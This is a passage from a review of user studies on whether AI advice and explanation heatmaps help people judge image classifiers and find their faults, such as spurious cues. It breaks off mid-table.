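Advice from an AI system can be persuasive on its own, even to people with medical training. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

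To find out what a heatmap adds to an AI system's advice, researchers have to compare the same advice with and without the heatmap. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* with 623 members of the public, who judged whether photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI system was right about ten of them. The table shows by how many percentage points people's accuracy changed when they saw the system's answer.

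| Shown with the system's answer | When the answer was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation from a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Heatmaps made people only slightly more likely to follow the system than the answer alone did. Written explanations had a much larger effect in both directions. Xu and colleagues suggest that a fluent explanation persuades people more easily, whereas people have to work out what a heatmap means. Most of the harm in this task therefore came from the wrong answer itself, and the heatmap's failing was that it gave people no sign of the error.

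They also tested 153 primary care doctors on the harder task of naming the skin disease. The answer without any explanation helped the doctors most, although the differences between the explanations were not significant. The doctors' confidence rose significantly only when they saw a heatmap or a written explanation, and the heatmap brought no matching gain in accuracy.

The system's wrong answers hardly affected the doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protects people from bad advice. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the doctors' first diagnosis without help was right in only 11.5% of cases, so there were few correct diagnoses that bad advice could change. The comparison with 320 medical students is more convincing, since the students relied on the system more than the doctors did on the same task.

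Heatmaps can also lead doctors to diagnose disease in healthy patients. Sayres and colleagues (2019) reported such overdiagnosis among eye doctors who used a model's heatmaps to look for diabetic eye disease. One possible reason is that a heatmap rescaled to a fixed range always has a brightest spot, even on a healthy retina.

### Studies in which annotations helped

Other medical studies suggest the opposite. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with AI recommendations, and with both recommendations and Grad-CAM maps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. The article reports that when radiologists saw the recommendation before making their own judgement, they followed the altered ones in 36.1% of cases without a heatmap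 and 17.8% with one. When they saw the recommendation afterwards, heatmaps roughly halved how often it led them to change a correct judgement.

This is direct evidence against the idea that heatmaps always make errors more persuasive. But the study included few radiologists, and they always saw the heatmaps in the last of the three rounds, so practice with the same cases may have helped, even with a month between sessions. The errors were also artificial. The researchers changed the recommendation and not the model, so a heatmap computed for the model's original output could have contradicted the altered recommendation. When a model makes a genuine mistake, its heatmap comes from the same mistaken calculation and may be less useful as a warning.

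In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues had 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant read every scan three times, in separate sessions: without AI, with an AI prediction, and with a prediction and annotations. Participants lost more accuracy by ignoring correct advice than by following incorrect advice. The annotations made them less likely to ignore correct advice and improved their performance, particularly on difficult scans with bleeding.

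The results later appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) gives an odds ratio of 1.84 for a correct diagnosis with correct, annotated AI advice compared with no AI. For a doctor who diagnoses 80% of scans correctly without AI, that would mean an increase to about 88%. The improvement includes the benefit of both the correct prediction and the annotations.

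It is also unclear whether the annotations were heatmaps in the sense used here. Gaube and colleagues call them only "annotations", and Yesil describes annotated overlays on the scans. They might be the output of an attribution method or marks showing where bleeding is suspected. This matters because a doctor can check a marked bleed by looking at the scan, but can't check that way whether a heatmap shows what the model relied on. The trial supports the claim that annotations help doctors use good advice, but it does not show whether doctors can judge a model from its heatmaps.

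### Does the first impression stick?

If confirmation bias is strong, people who first see a model do well should later excuse its mistakes. An earlier experiment by Nourani and colleagues found something similar. People who saw correct answers early relied on the system too much, while those who saw errors early underestimated it.

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 713 people and found only small effects. Participants saw blurred photographs of people with a box that supposedly showed where a classifier had found the face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In one experiment, depending on the condition, the share of correct boxes rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second, fell from 80% to 40%, or stayed at 60%.

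Participants generally corrected bad boxes. The order of the model's errors made a clear difference only for wrong boxes on difficult photographs, where the box's average overlap with the participant's final choice was 19% if most errors had come early and 24% otherwise. Trust ratings were nearly the same in all three groups. In a second experiment, the model's accuracy changed between two sessions, after what participants believed was an update. The order had no effect on how much they agreed with the model in the second session.

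This is good evidence that early impressions need not distort people's corrections, but it comes from a task in which people could see the right answer for themselves. The classifier was fictitious, and everyone knew that the box belonged around the face. People can't judge a real heatmap this way, because a faithful one may miss the dog. Following the same instructions would mean "correcting" the heatmap towards what they expected.

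### Remedies that researchers have tested

A common recommendation is to decide before seeing the AI system's answer. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to decide either before or after seeing the system's answer, then gave everyone a second chance to decide. Final accuracy did not differ detectably between the two orders, either for the public or for doctors. They report that seeing the system's answer first led to worse results when that answer was wrong. Among the public, the share of people who followed the system completely was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when they saw its answer first, but this difference was not statistically significant. The measure is also rough, because each member of the public saw only two wrong answers, and anyone who missed both counted as having followed the system completely.

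Deciding before seeing the AI's advice can also make people too attached to their own answer. *Calibrating Reliance* reports on more than 300 medical professionals who all decided first. The advice raised their average accuracy by two percentage points, but ignoring it was a more common problem than relying on it too much. Whether deciding first is worthwhile therefore depends on which of these errors does more harm and how often the system is wrong.

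Showing explanations for several labels at once, as in the distinction task of Kim and colleagues, at least gives viewers maps to compare, and would expose cases like Rudin's matching husky and flute maps. The results on birds suggest that this is not enough when the classifier is wrong, since people then did no better than guessing. Adding a map from an object highlighter would be a similar precaution. If that map looks the same as the classifier's heatmap, viewers can learn little about the classifier from seeing that its heatmap covers the object.

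Another alternative is to show people training examples, which has had mixed results. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, showing nearest neighbours from the training set gave the best results on ImageNet, partly because participants could use them to spot mistakes that a heatmap did not reveal. The classifier labelled one photograph of a bee-eater "lorikeet", and the heatmap marked the bird. The three lorikeets shown as neighbours had a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacked, so a participant could see that the label was wrong. With the full mix of dog photographs, including the adversarial ones, the neighbours made people less accurate. They often showed a breed almost identical to the right one, and most participants did not know dogs well enough to tell the difference.

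## Do heatmaps help people predict what a classifier will do?

People who accept a classifier's wrong answers because the heatmaps look right may still have learned something about the classifier. Researchers test this by asking people to predict its answers on new photographs. This is forward simulation again, but people predict the classifier's label instead of a single unit's response.

### How the test works

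Most of these experiments start with a training phase, in which participants see photographs with the classifier's answers. Some participants also see heatmaps. In the test phase, everyone sees new photographs without the classifier's answers and predicts what each answer was. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the classifier's answer, even when the classifier is wrong.

Researchers have to decide whether to show heatmaps during the test as well. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, give an extreme example of the risk of showing them. If a heatmap always marked the upper half of a photograph when the classifier detected a bird and the lower half when it did not, people could score 100% without learning how the classifier detects birds. Hiding the heatmaps during the test prevents this, but it also makes the task harder,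 because people have to apply what they learned to photographs without heatmaps.

With two possible labels, guessing predicts the classifier's answer 50% of the time, but people can do better than that without heatmaps. If the classifier is right about 90% of the test photographs, a person who simply names the animal will match 90% of its answers. Researchers can remove this advantage by choosing photographs so that the classifier is wrong about half of them, but people can still learn from its answers alone, for instance by noticing that every animal it calls a wolf is standing on snow. A fair test of heatmaps therefore needs a control group that sees the same photographs and answers without heatmaps.

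In *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested how well 68 people could predict the output of an object detector that finds vehicles in driving scenes. Participants marked the vehicles they expected it to find and the things they expected it to mistake for vehicles, and judged whether covering part of a vehicle would change the detector's output. Everyone then studied the detector's real output on 32 other images, and one group also saw heatmaps. Both groups got better at predicting false alarms and the effect of covering a vehicle, by about the same amount. Without the group that saw no heatmaps, the whole improvement would have seemed to come from the heatmaps. Neither group got better at predicting which vehicles the detector would miss.

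### Cats, wolves, leaves and foxes

Alqaraawi and colleagues tested 64 people with technical backgrounds. Each participant saw 14 photographs and predicted whether the classifier would report a cat in seven of them and a horse in the other seven. Next to each photograph were twelve similar ones from the training data, with the classifier's answers. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these twelve, but nobody saw a heatmap for the photograph they were making a prediction about.

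People with heatmaps predicted 60.7% of the classifier's answers correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct answer in 14. Both groups would have done better by answering "yes" every time, which would have scored 71% because the classifier reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs (four times wrongly). Participants could not have known this, but it is another reason not to use 50% as the baseline for success.

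People mostly expected the classifier to be right. Across both groups, they correctly predicted 79.4% of its answers when it found a real animal, 46.9% when it reported an animal that was not there, and 36.7% when it missed one. Among people who saw heatmaps, the last two figures were 49.2% and 43.8%. This implies that people without heatmaps correctly predicted only about 30% of the misses, so most of the benefit came from these cases. Alqaraawi and colleagues warn against reading much into these differences, because they did not fully balance the order of the photographs and included none in which the classifier correctly reported nothing.

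They also asked participants which features the classifier used. With heatmaps, 83.9% of the features people named were things a heatmap can mark, such as ears or legs, compared with 54.6% without. People without heatmaps more often named general properties such as colour or background. The heatmaps changed what people noticed. If a general property such as contrast caused some of the errors, the heatmaps may have drawn attention away from it.

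A much larger experiment shows that the benefit depends on the task. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people online and analysed the results of about 240 in each of three tasks:

- **Wolves and huskies.** The classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass, and not on the animal.
- **Leaves.** The classifier distinguished two plant families whose leaves have similar shapes, so people had to notice details such as veins and edges.
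- **Foxes.** The classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

Each participant completed three rounds, each with five training photographs and seven test photographs. Participants saw no heatmaps during the test. In the wolf and fox tasks, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help participants predict its answers. One control group saw no heatmaps at all. Another saw maps computed from the photograph alone, to check whether any coloured picture would make people pay more attention. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

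| Shown during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heatmap | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map made without the classifier | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Gradient times input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | 74.9% | 82.6% | 55.4% |

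Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly in the wolf task. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped significantly in the leaf task. No method helped in the fox task. Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another, since the plain gradient was the least useful method for wolves and among the most useful for leaves.

The leaf results show again why chance is the wrong comparison. People who saw no heatmaps scored 75%, so most of the gap between chance (50%) and 85% did not come from heatmaps.

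Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail on the foxes because they show which part of the image the classifier relies on, but not which feature of that part matters, such as whether an ear is pointed or broad. To test this, they automatically measured how similar the highlighted regions looked for the two labels. Heatmaps helped less when the regions looked more alike, and the similarity was high for every method on the foxes. The explanation is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from comparing only three tasks, which also differ in other ways.

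### Guessing the wrong label

Heatmaps can also make predictions worse. In *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, Shen and Huang (2020) told online workers that a classifier had mislabelled a photograph, gave them the correct label, and asked which of five other labels the classifier had chosen. The remaining four were random ImageNet labels. There was no training phase. One group also saw five heatmaps of the photograph, made with three methods.

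In the first experiment, workers who saw heatmaps identified the classifier's label 73% of the time, and those who didn't see them did so 81% of the time. The two conditions used different photographs, and most workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs for both conditions, with different workers in each. Accuracy was lower, at 63% with heatmaps and 73% without, but the difference was similar. Guessing would give 20%, so without the control group, the 63% would have seemed to show that heatmaps helped.

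Almost all of the drop in accuracy in the second experiment came from 112 photographs in which the classifier had confused two similar-looking things. On these, heatmaps lowered people's accuracy from 84% to 66%. The false options were random, so people could usually find the answer by choosing the label that most resembled the object. The heatmaps may have distracted them from doing this. Shen and Huang acknowledge that showing several kinds of heatmap together may have made each less effective.

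Heatmaps also lowered people's accuracy, from 59% to 41%, on 18 photographs in which the classifier had probably relied on the surroundings, for example by answering "shower curtain" for a bathroom without one. The result for wolves was different, although the classifier relied on the surroundings there too. In the wolf task, people could see the background highlighted in one photograph after another and learn a rule, whereas here they had to interpret each photograph separately.

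### The pattern across 68 studies

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies that measured how people performed with heatmaps of images. The tasks included predicting a model's output (forward simulation), finding faults and classifying images with a model's help. Of the 47 studies that compared performance with and without heatmaps, 55.3% showed some benefit, 70.2% some null effect and 29.8% some harm, and a single study could show more than one of these.

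These percentages add up to more than 100% because one study can report several outcomes. If heatmaps help people with one kind of photograph, make no difference for a second and mislead them about a third, the study counts three times. So the review does not show that heatmaps help 55% of the time. Müller cautions that the figures do not reflect how large or consistent an effect was. A study may also have found no effect only because it had too few participants to detect one. Just over half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis of performance.

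The differences between tasks are more informative. Heatmaps helped when people had to say which parts of an image affected the answer, which is what heatmaps are designed to show. They also helped fairly consistently when people were looking for a bias, the subject of the next section. But when people had to predict the model's answer, no study found a consistent benefit. Whether heatmaps helped depended on what people had to work out to make the prediction. Heatmaps helped them learn how a model tells similar leaves apart, but didn't help them learn why it confuses similar animals.

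Heatmaps rarely helped people classify images themselves. This was true for everyday objects, similar bird species, and the medical scans and sonar images that experts read. One exception was teaching, where people who saw heatmaps as feedback while learning to distinguish similar categories did better on a later test.

Müller also found that heatmaps tend to help people judge the model mainly when it is wrong, because a heatmap can reveal that the model relied on the wrong thing. When people are judging the image, heatmaps tend to help only if the model is right, because then they can direct people to the right place. The foxes are an exception because their heatmaps looked almost the same for right and wrong answers.

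Müller concludes that heatmaps are useful when the difficult part of a task is knowing where to look. This is supported by the studies that combined heatmaps with information about what the model had recognised in the marked area, such as similar photographs. In all of them, the combination worked better than heatmaps alone. Still, several task categories contain only two or three studies, and in about half of the publications the user study evaluated a new technique, which may favour positive results.

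### When the heatmap gives away the answer

If heatmaps fail because current methods are inaccurate, a more accurate method might work. Im and colleagues tested this by including an "oracle", an artificial heatmap designed to be simple and to point to the right answer. All 43 participants had some experience of machine learning, and each did two tasks.

In the first task, participants compared two classifiers that were supposed to detect buses and trains. One worked properly, and the other had been trained on photographs in which cars, vans and trucks were labelled as buses or trains. After studying 32 examples with both classifiers' answers, participants said which classifier was more likely to be right about each of 12 new photographs. When a classifier reported a bus or train, the oracle marked a vehicle, or a plain rectangle if there was no vehicle. When it did not, the oracle marked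 some other object. If both classifiers gave the same answer, the more confident one got the brighter map. The difference between the two maps always indicated the correct choice.

In the second task, participants predicted whether blurring a large part of a photograph would change the working classifier's answer. Here the oracle gave useful information but not the exact answer to every question. The table shows the average accuracy.

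| Heatmaps shown | Choosing the better classifier | Predicting the effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, training only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, training only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, training and test | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, training and test | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, training and test | 75.6% | 68.1% |

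No heatmap made a statistically significant difference on either task after correction for the number of comparisons. But each group had only about six people, and the averages are uncertain by around ten percentage points either way, so the experiment cannot rule out a useful benefit. More tellingly, people shown the oracle still chose the wrong classifier about a quarter of the time, and they interpreted its simple patterns in very different ways.

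The heatmaps did affect how people described the classifiers. In the first task, 41.7% of those with the oracle mentioned that one classifier wrongly reported cars, compared with 16.7% of those without heatmaps. The pattern in the second task was even simpler. If the classifier reported no bus or train in the original photograph, blurring did not change its answer. Most people without heatmaps noticed this (83.3%), but few people with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM did (12.5%). The groups were very small, but these results suggest that a heatmap can distract people from a pattern they would otherwise have found in the classifier's answers.

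### Heatmaps of known correctness

Baer and colleagues measured how much a heatmap's correctness affects what people learn from it. They needed a heatmap they knew was correct, so they simulated a classifier that followed a rule they had chosen. They also avoided photographs, because people can rely on what they recognise in a photograph and may succeed even when the heatmap is poor.

Participants saw *time series*, which are curves of values over time. Each curve had 200 points, with random ups and downs plus one added feature, 30 points wide, at a random position. The simulated AI answered "A" if the feature was a peak and "B" if it was a valley. The random part of the curve had peaks and valleys of similar size, so people needed the heatmap to find the added one. The heatmap marked the feature's position but did not show whether it was a peak or a valley.

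Each of the 200 participants saw heatmaps at one of four levels of correctness. At 100%, the coloured area lay on the feature. For the other levels, Baer and colleagues shifted it sideways so that 85%, 70% or 55% of it still covered the feature. The heatmaps otherwise looked alike. Participants made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without, and saw the heatmap each time. Guessing would get 50% of predictions right.

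| Correctness of the heatmap | Participants | Average accuracy | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, because the true difference could be anything from a loss of 14.8 percentage points to a gain of 1.7. Baer and colleagues found no meaningful difference between 70% and 55%, and could rule out a loss of ten points or more. They take this to suggest a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors matter little. A simpler reading is that people at 70% were already close to guessing, so their accuracy could hardly fall further.

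Participants' scores were split in a way the averages don't show. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 people correctly predicted at least 80% of the answers, while many of the others stayed near 50%. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody scored above 75%. Less correct heatmaps therefore lowered scores mainly by reducing the number of people who worked out how to make good predictions, rather than by lowering everyone's score slightly.

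It is unclear why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. The random part of a curve sometimes hid the feature, so even someone who knew the rule might not have scored 100%, but that does not explain scores near 50%. The heatmaps showed people where to look, but people still had to work out that the shape of the curve there mattered. Some may never have looked at the shape. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the coloured areas when asked what the AI used. Even among the 23 people who scored at least 80% with perfect heatmaps, only 12 named the rule, while nine named a wrong one and two reported no pattern.

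This is the best evidence that incorrect heatmaps impair understanding, since only their correctness varied. But the levels may not apply to photographs. If a coloured patch lies slightly to one side of a dog's face, a viewer can guess that the face matters, but a random curve gives no basis for such a guess. Every group also saw heatmaps, so the experiment cannot show whether a 55% correct heatmap is worse than none.

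### Do faithfulness scores identify the useful heatmaps?

For real classifiers, developers have to estimate a heatmap's correctness with scores such as the deletion score. Colin and colleagues compared each method's deletion score with how much the method had helped people. They found at most a weak relationship, which may have been negative. Some of the methods that helped least on wolves and leaves had some of the best scores. Müller reports that computed scores and user studies typically disagree.

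This is compatible with the result for time series. Baer and colleagues set the correctness themselves and varied it widely, while a deletion score is an imperfect estimate of correctness. Heatmaps from different methods also differ in detail and clutter, which can matter more to a viewer than a small difference in correctness.

Kares and colleagues compared computed scores, performance and ratings in one study. They assigned each of 166 information technology graduates to one of three heatmap methods (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME). For each of 12 labels, participants saw three photographs with heatmaps and estimated how often the classifier was right about that label. They also judged which of six other photographs it would classify correctly.

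| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong judgements about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction with the heatmaps (out of 5) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Trust in the heatmaps (out of 5) | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.41 |
| Computed scores on which the method came first (of 7) | 2 | 4 | 1 |

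Guided Backpropagation had the best computed scores, but people estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM. On single photographs, Grad-CAM was significantly better than LIME but not than Guided Backpropagation. Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the three methods. The differences in performance were small, and because there was no comparison group without heatmaps, the results don't show whether any of the three methods helped.

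Kares and colleagues also checked, for each method, whether people estimated accuracy better on labels whose heatmaps had better computed scores. The relationship was significant for 12 of the 21 combinations of method and score, but in seven of those 12, better scores went with worse estimates. For example, people did better on labels whose heatmaps were less stable under small changes to the image. Deletion and the share of a heatmap inside the box around the object were the only scores for which every significant relationship was in the expected direction. With only 12 labels, these relationships could easily reflect other differences between the labels, such as how easy it is to guess the classifier's accuracy from the photographs alone, so they are a weak basis for choosing any score as a substitute for testing people.

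### Ratings and preferences

People's own reports of whether they understand a heatmap are unreliable, although they are easier to collect than test results. In a study by Kares and colleagues, 96% of participants agreed, after the instructions and two practice rounds, that they had a good understanding of how to evaluate a classifier with heatmaps, but they then misjudged more than a third of the photographs.

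In the time-series experiment, 59% of people with fully correct heatmaps said they understood how the AI worked. So did 40% of those whose heatmaps were 70% correct and 37% of those whose heatmaps were 55% correct, although both groups did little better than guessing. The correlation between people's ratings and their accuracy was weak to moderate with fully correct heatmaps (0.28 to 0.43) and mostly near zero with less correct ones. The ratings were therefore least informative when the heatmaps contained errors, and users of a real classifier usually can't tell when they do.

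Some papers that propose new heatmap methods still rely on ratings or preferences. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) divide a photograph into regions of similar colour and give each region a share of the classifier's score. They report that the 20 people in their user study preferred these heatmaps. But the photograph, not the classifier, determines where the boundaries between regions can fall, so the heatmaps will tend to follow the outlines of objects whatever the classifier has learned. This may make them more appealing and easier to read, but people's preference for them is not evidence that they understand the classifier better.

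In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) changed how the classifier learns instead of how the heatmap is computed. They trained it to resist small, deliberately harmful changes to its input, and smoothed some of its internal activations. They then asked 65 graduate students with computer vision experience to rate gradient maps from three classifiers: an ordinary one, one trained to resist harmful changes, and one that also had smoothed activations. When shown the three maps side by side, 58% of participants found the third classifier's map the easiest to understand. That map also received the highest ratings for giving enough information (3.33 out of 5, against 2.08 for the ordinary classifier) and for trust in the classification (3.14 against 2.02).

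The classifiers that people trusted more were less accurate on ordinary images. On the two image collections in the user study, the ordinary classifier was right about 90% of the time and the one with both changes about 80%. The latter resisted harmful changes to images far better, so it may deserve more trust in some settings, but the heatmaps did not show participants either property. Some participants judged its heatmaps by plausibility, praising them for matching the object.

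The new maps might also help people predict what the classifiers will do, but neither paper reports a test of this. Such a test need not be expensive, since Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one heatmap method on one of their three tasks at about $50.

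## Do the displays help people find a classifier's faults?

Someone who can't predict a classifier's answers may still notice that it relies on the wrong thing. The strongest argument for visual tools is that they can help people find such faults.

Test accuracy often doesn't reveal these faults, because test images usually come from the same source as the training images and contain the same spurious cues. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, trained a classifier to tell smiling faces from unsmiling ones. They put a watermark on every photograph, usually bold on smiling faces and faint on the others. The classifier correctly labeled 94% of new photographs with the same pattern, but only 51% when the watermark was unrelated to the smile.

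### Snow behind the wolves

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

In "Why Should I Trust You?", 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten of a classifier's answers about photographs of wolves and huskies. Eight answers were right. In the other two, the classifier called a husky on snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the same questions.

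Before seeing the explanations, 12 of the 27 students mentioned the snow or background, but only as one possibility. Afterwards, 25 did, with much more certainty. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3.

The effect is large, but the experiment had no group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of it. Colin and colleagues' later wolf task had a control group, and heatmaps also helped people there learn that a classifier relied on the background.

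The conditions were also favourable. Snow is easy to see and to name, and nearly half the students had already thought of it. The researchers had chosen ten photographs that made the pattern clear, whereas a developer has to decide which of thousands to inspect. For text classifiers, Ribeiro and colleagues found that people chose the better of two classifiers more often when an algorithm picked a varied set of examples than when the examples were picked at random. They left the question of how to pick images to future work.

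### The tag on the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found a fault that nobody had planted. They examined a neural network and an older type of model, a Fisher vector classifier, both trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a widely used collection of 9,963 photographs. Both classifiers recognised horses well.

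The heatmaps came from *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which divides the class score among the units of each earlier layer in turn, back to the pixels. Each unit divides its share among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to it. If a unit's share is 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2.

For some horse photographs, the network's heatmap marked the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's heatmap marked a tag in the lower left corner that named the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and it was distinctive of those photographs.

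Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed this by altering photographs. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" answer but barely changed the network's. Adding a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

They first noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, which is not surprising for such a common cue. If a fifth of the photographs contain a cue, a random sample of ten includes it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. For a cue in 1% of photographs, the probability is only 10%. To find rarer patterns, they developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which groups the heatmaps of a whole collection. One way to measure the similarity of two heatmaps hᵢ and hⱼ is

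sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The similarity is 1 for identical maps and close to 0 for very different ones, and σ sets how quickly it falls. SpRAy puts the similarities into a matrix S and computes the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹S, where D is the diagonal matrix of S's row sums. If the maps form groups with no similarity between one group and another, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups. The number of small eigenvalues before a jump therefore suggests how many groups there are, and a person can then look at examples from each.

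For the Fisher vector classifier, SpRAy found four groups of horse photographs. The heatmaps marked the horse and rider in one group, and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the remaining two groups, one of upright photographs and one of wide photographs, they marked the tag.

SpRAy was more useful on the neural network, which had seemed sound. The researchers had padded the borders of photographs to make them square, and on aeroplane photographs the padding was mostly plain blue. The network had learned to use this padding, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed the problem when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 labels by hand, and found it only because the aeroplane heatmaps fell into clearly separate groups. A tool that leads developers to a second bug is valuable because they often stop at the first apparent one.

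A person still has to look at the groups of heatmaps and recognise the fault. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) reduces this work by ranking labels according to how clearly their heatmaps separate into groups, so that people can start with the most suspicious labels.

### Would a tester reject the classifier?

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted several kinds of bug and asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The testers saw photographs of dogs with the classifier's answers and heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. The table gives the median ratings for a sound classifier and two faulty ones.

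| Classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Testers also firmly rejected a classifier whose top layer had random weights and one that was given breeds it had never learned. But they judged these two, and the one trained with wrong labels, mainly by the classifiers' answers. People who can recognize the breeds can spot a wrong answer without a heatmap. The paper notes that people may rely less on the answers in tasks where they have no expertise.

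With the classifier that relied on the background, however, most testers said the heatmaps failed to highlight the part they expected. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps therefore seem to have helped, though some testers still recommended the classifier. Integrated Gradients maps did not lower the median rating. In a separate test with birds on sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, maps from most of the methods did mark the background, so at least part of the testers' difficulty was in using a correct map to decide whether to recommend the classifier.

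Heatmaps are a poor way to find mislabelled training images. Adebayo and colleagues trained one network with an image's correct label and another with the wrong label. The two networks' heatmaps of that image had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the heatmap method.

### Image or caption?

People may be unable to tell from a heatmap which of two cues matters more to a classifier, even when they know what both cues are. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) tested this using photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions printed on them. In some training sets the caption always matched the photograph, and in others it was often or always random. The researchers estimated what each network relied on by measuring its accuracy on photographs without captions.

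Fifty online workers saw four photographs at a time, with Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad maps, and rated how important the image and the caption were to the network. They identified the more important one 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. One network relied mostly on the image of a cab, but people thought the caption mattered more.

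The horse tag was easier to interpret because the heatmap marked little else. When a map marks two things, a viewer has to compare a small bright patch with a larger, fainter one, and it isn't obvious how to add up the colours.

The same paper proposes *TCAV*, which tests a concept chosen by the user. The user collects images with the concept, such as stripes, and images without it. A simple classifier finds the direction v that best separates the two sets in one layer's activations. The sensitivity of a class score S to the concept is then

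∇S(a) · v

where a is the layer's activations for a photograph and ∇S(a) is the gradient of the score with respect to them. TCAV scores closely matched what the caption networks relied on. However, the comparison with heatmaps is uneven, because TCAV received the two concepts to compare and returned numbers, while people had to judge the maps by eye.

### Suspected and unsuspected cues

A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a hospital tag can check whether the heatmap marks the tag in an X-ray that has one, but a developer without that suspicion may look only at X-rays without tags. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied both situations with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted either a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training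 images for one label.

They then compared classifiers that relied on the cue with sound ones. A classifier counted as reliant if adding the cue to other images made it give the associated label more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. The table shows the similarity (SSIM) between the heatmaps of images with a tag and an ideal map that marks only the tag.

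| Images and classifier | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
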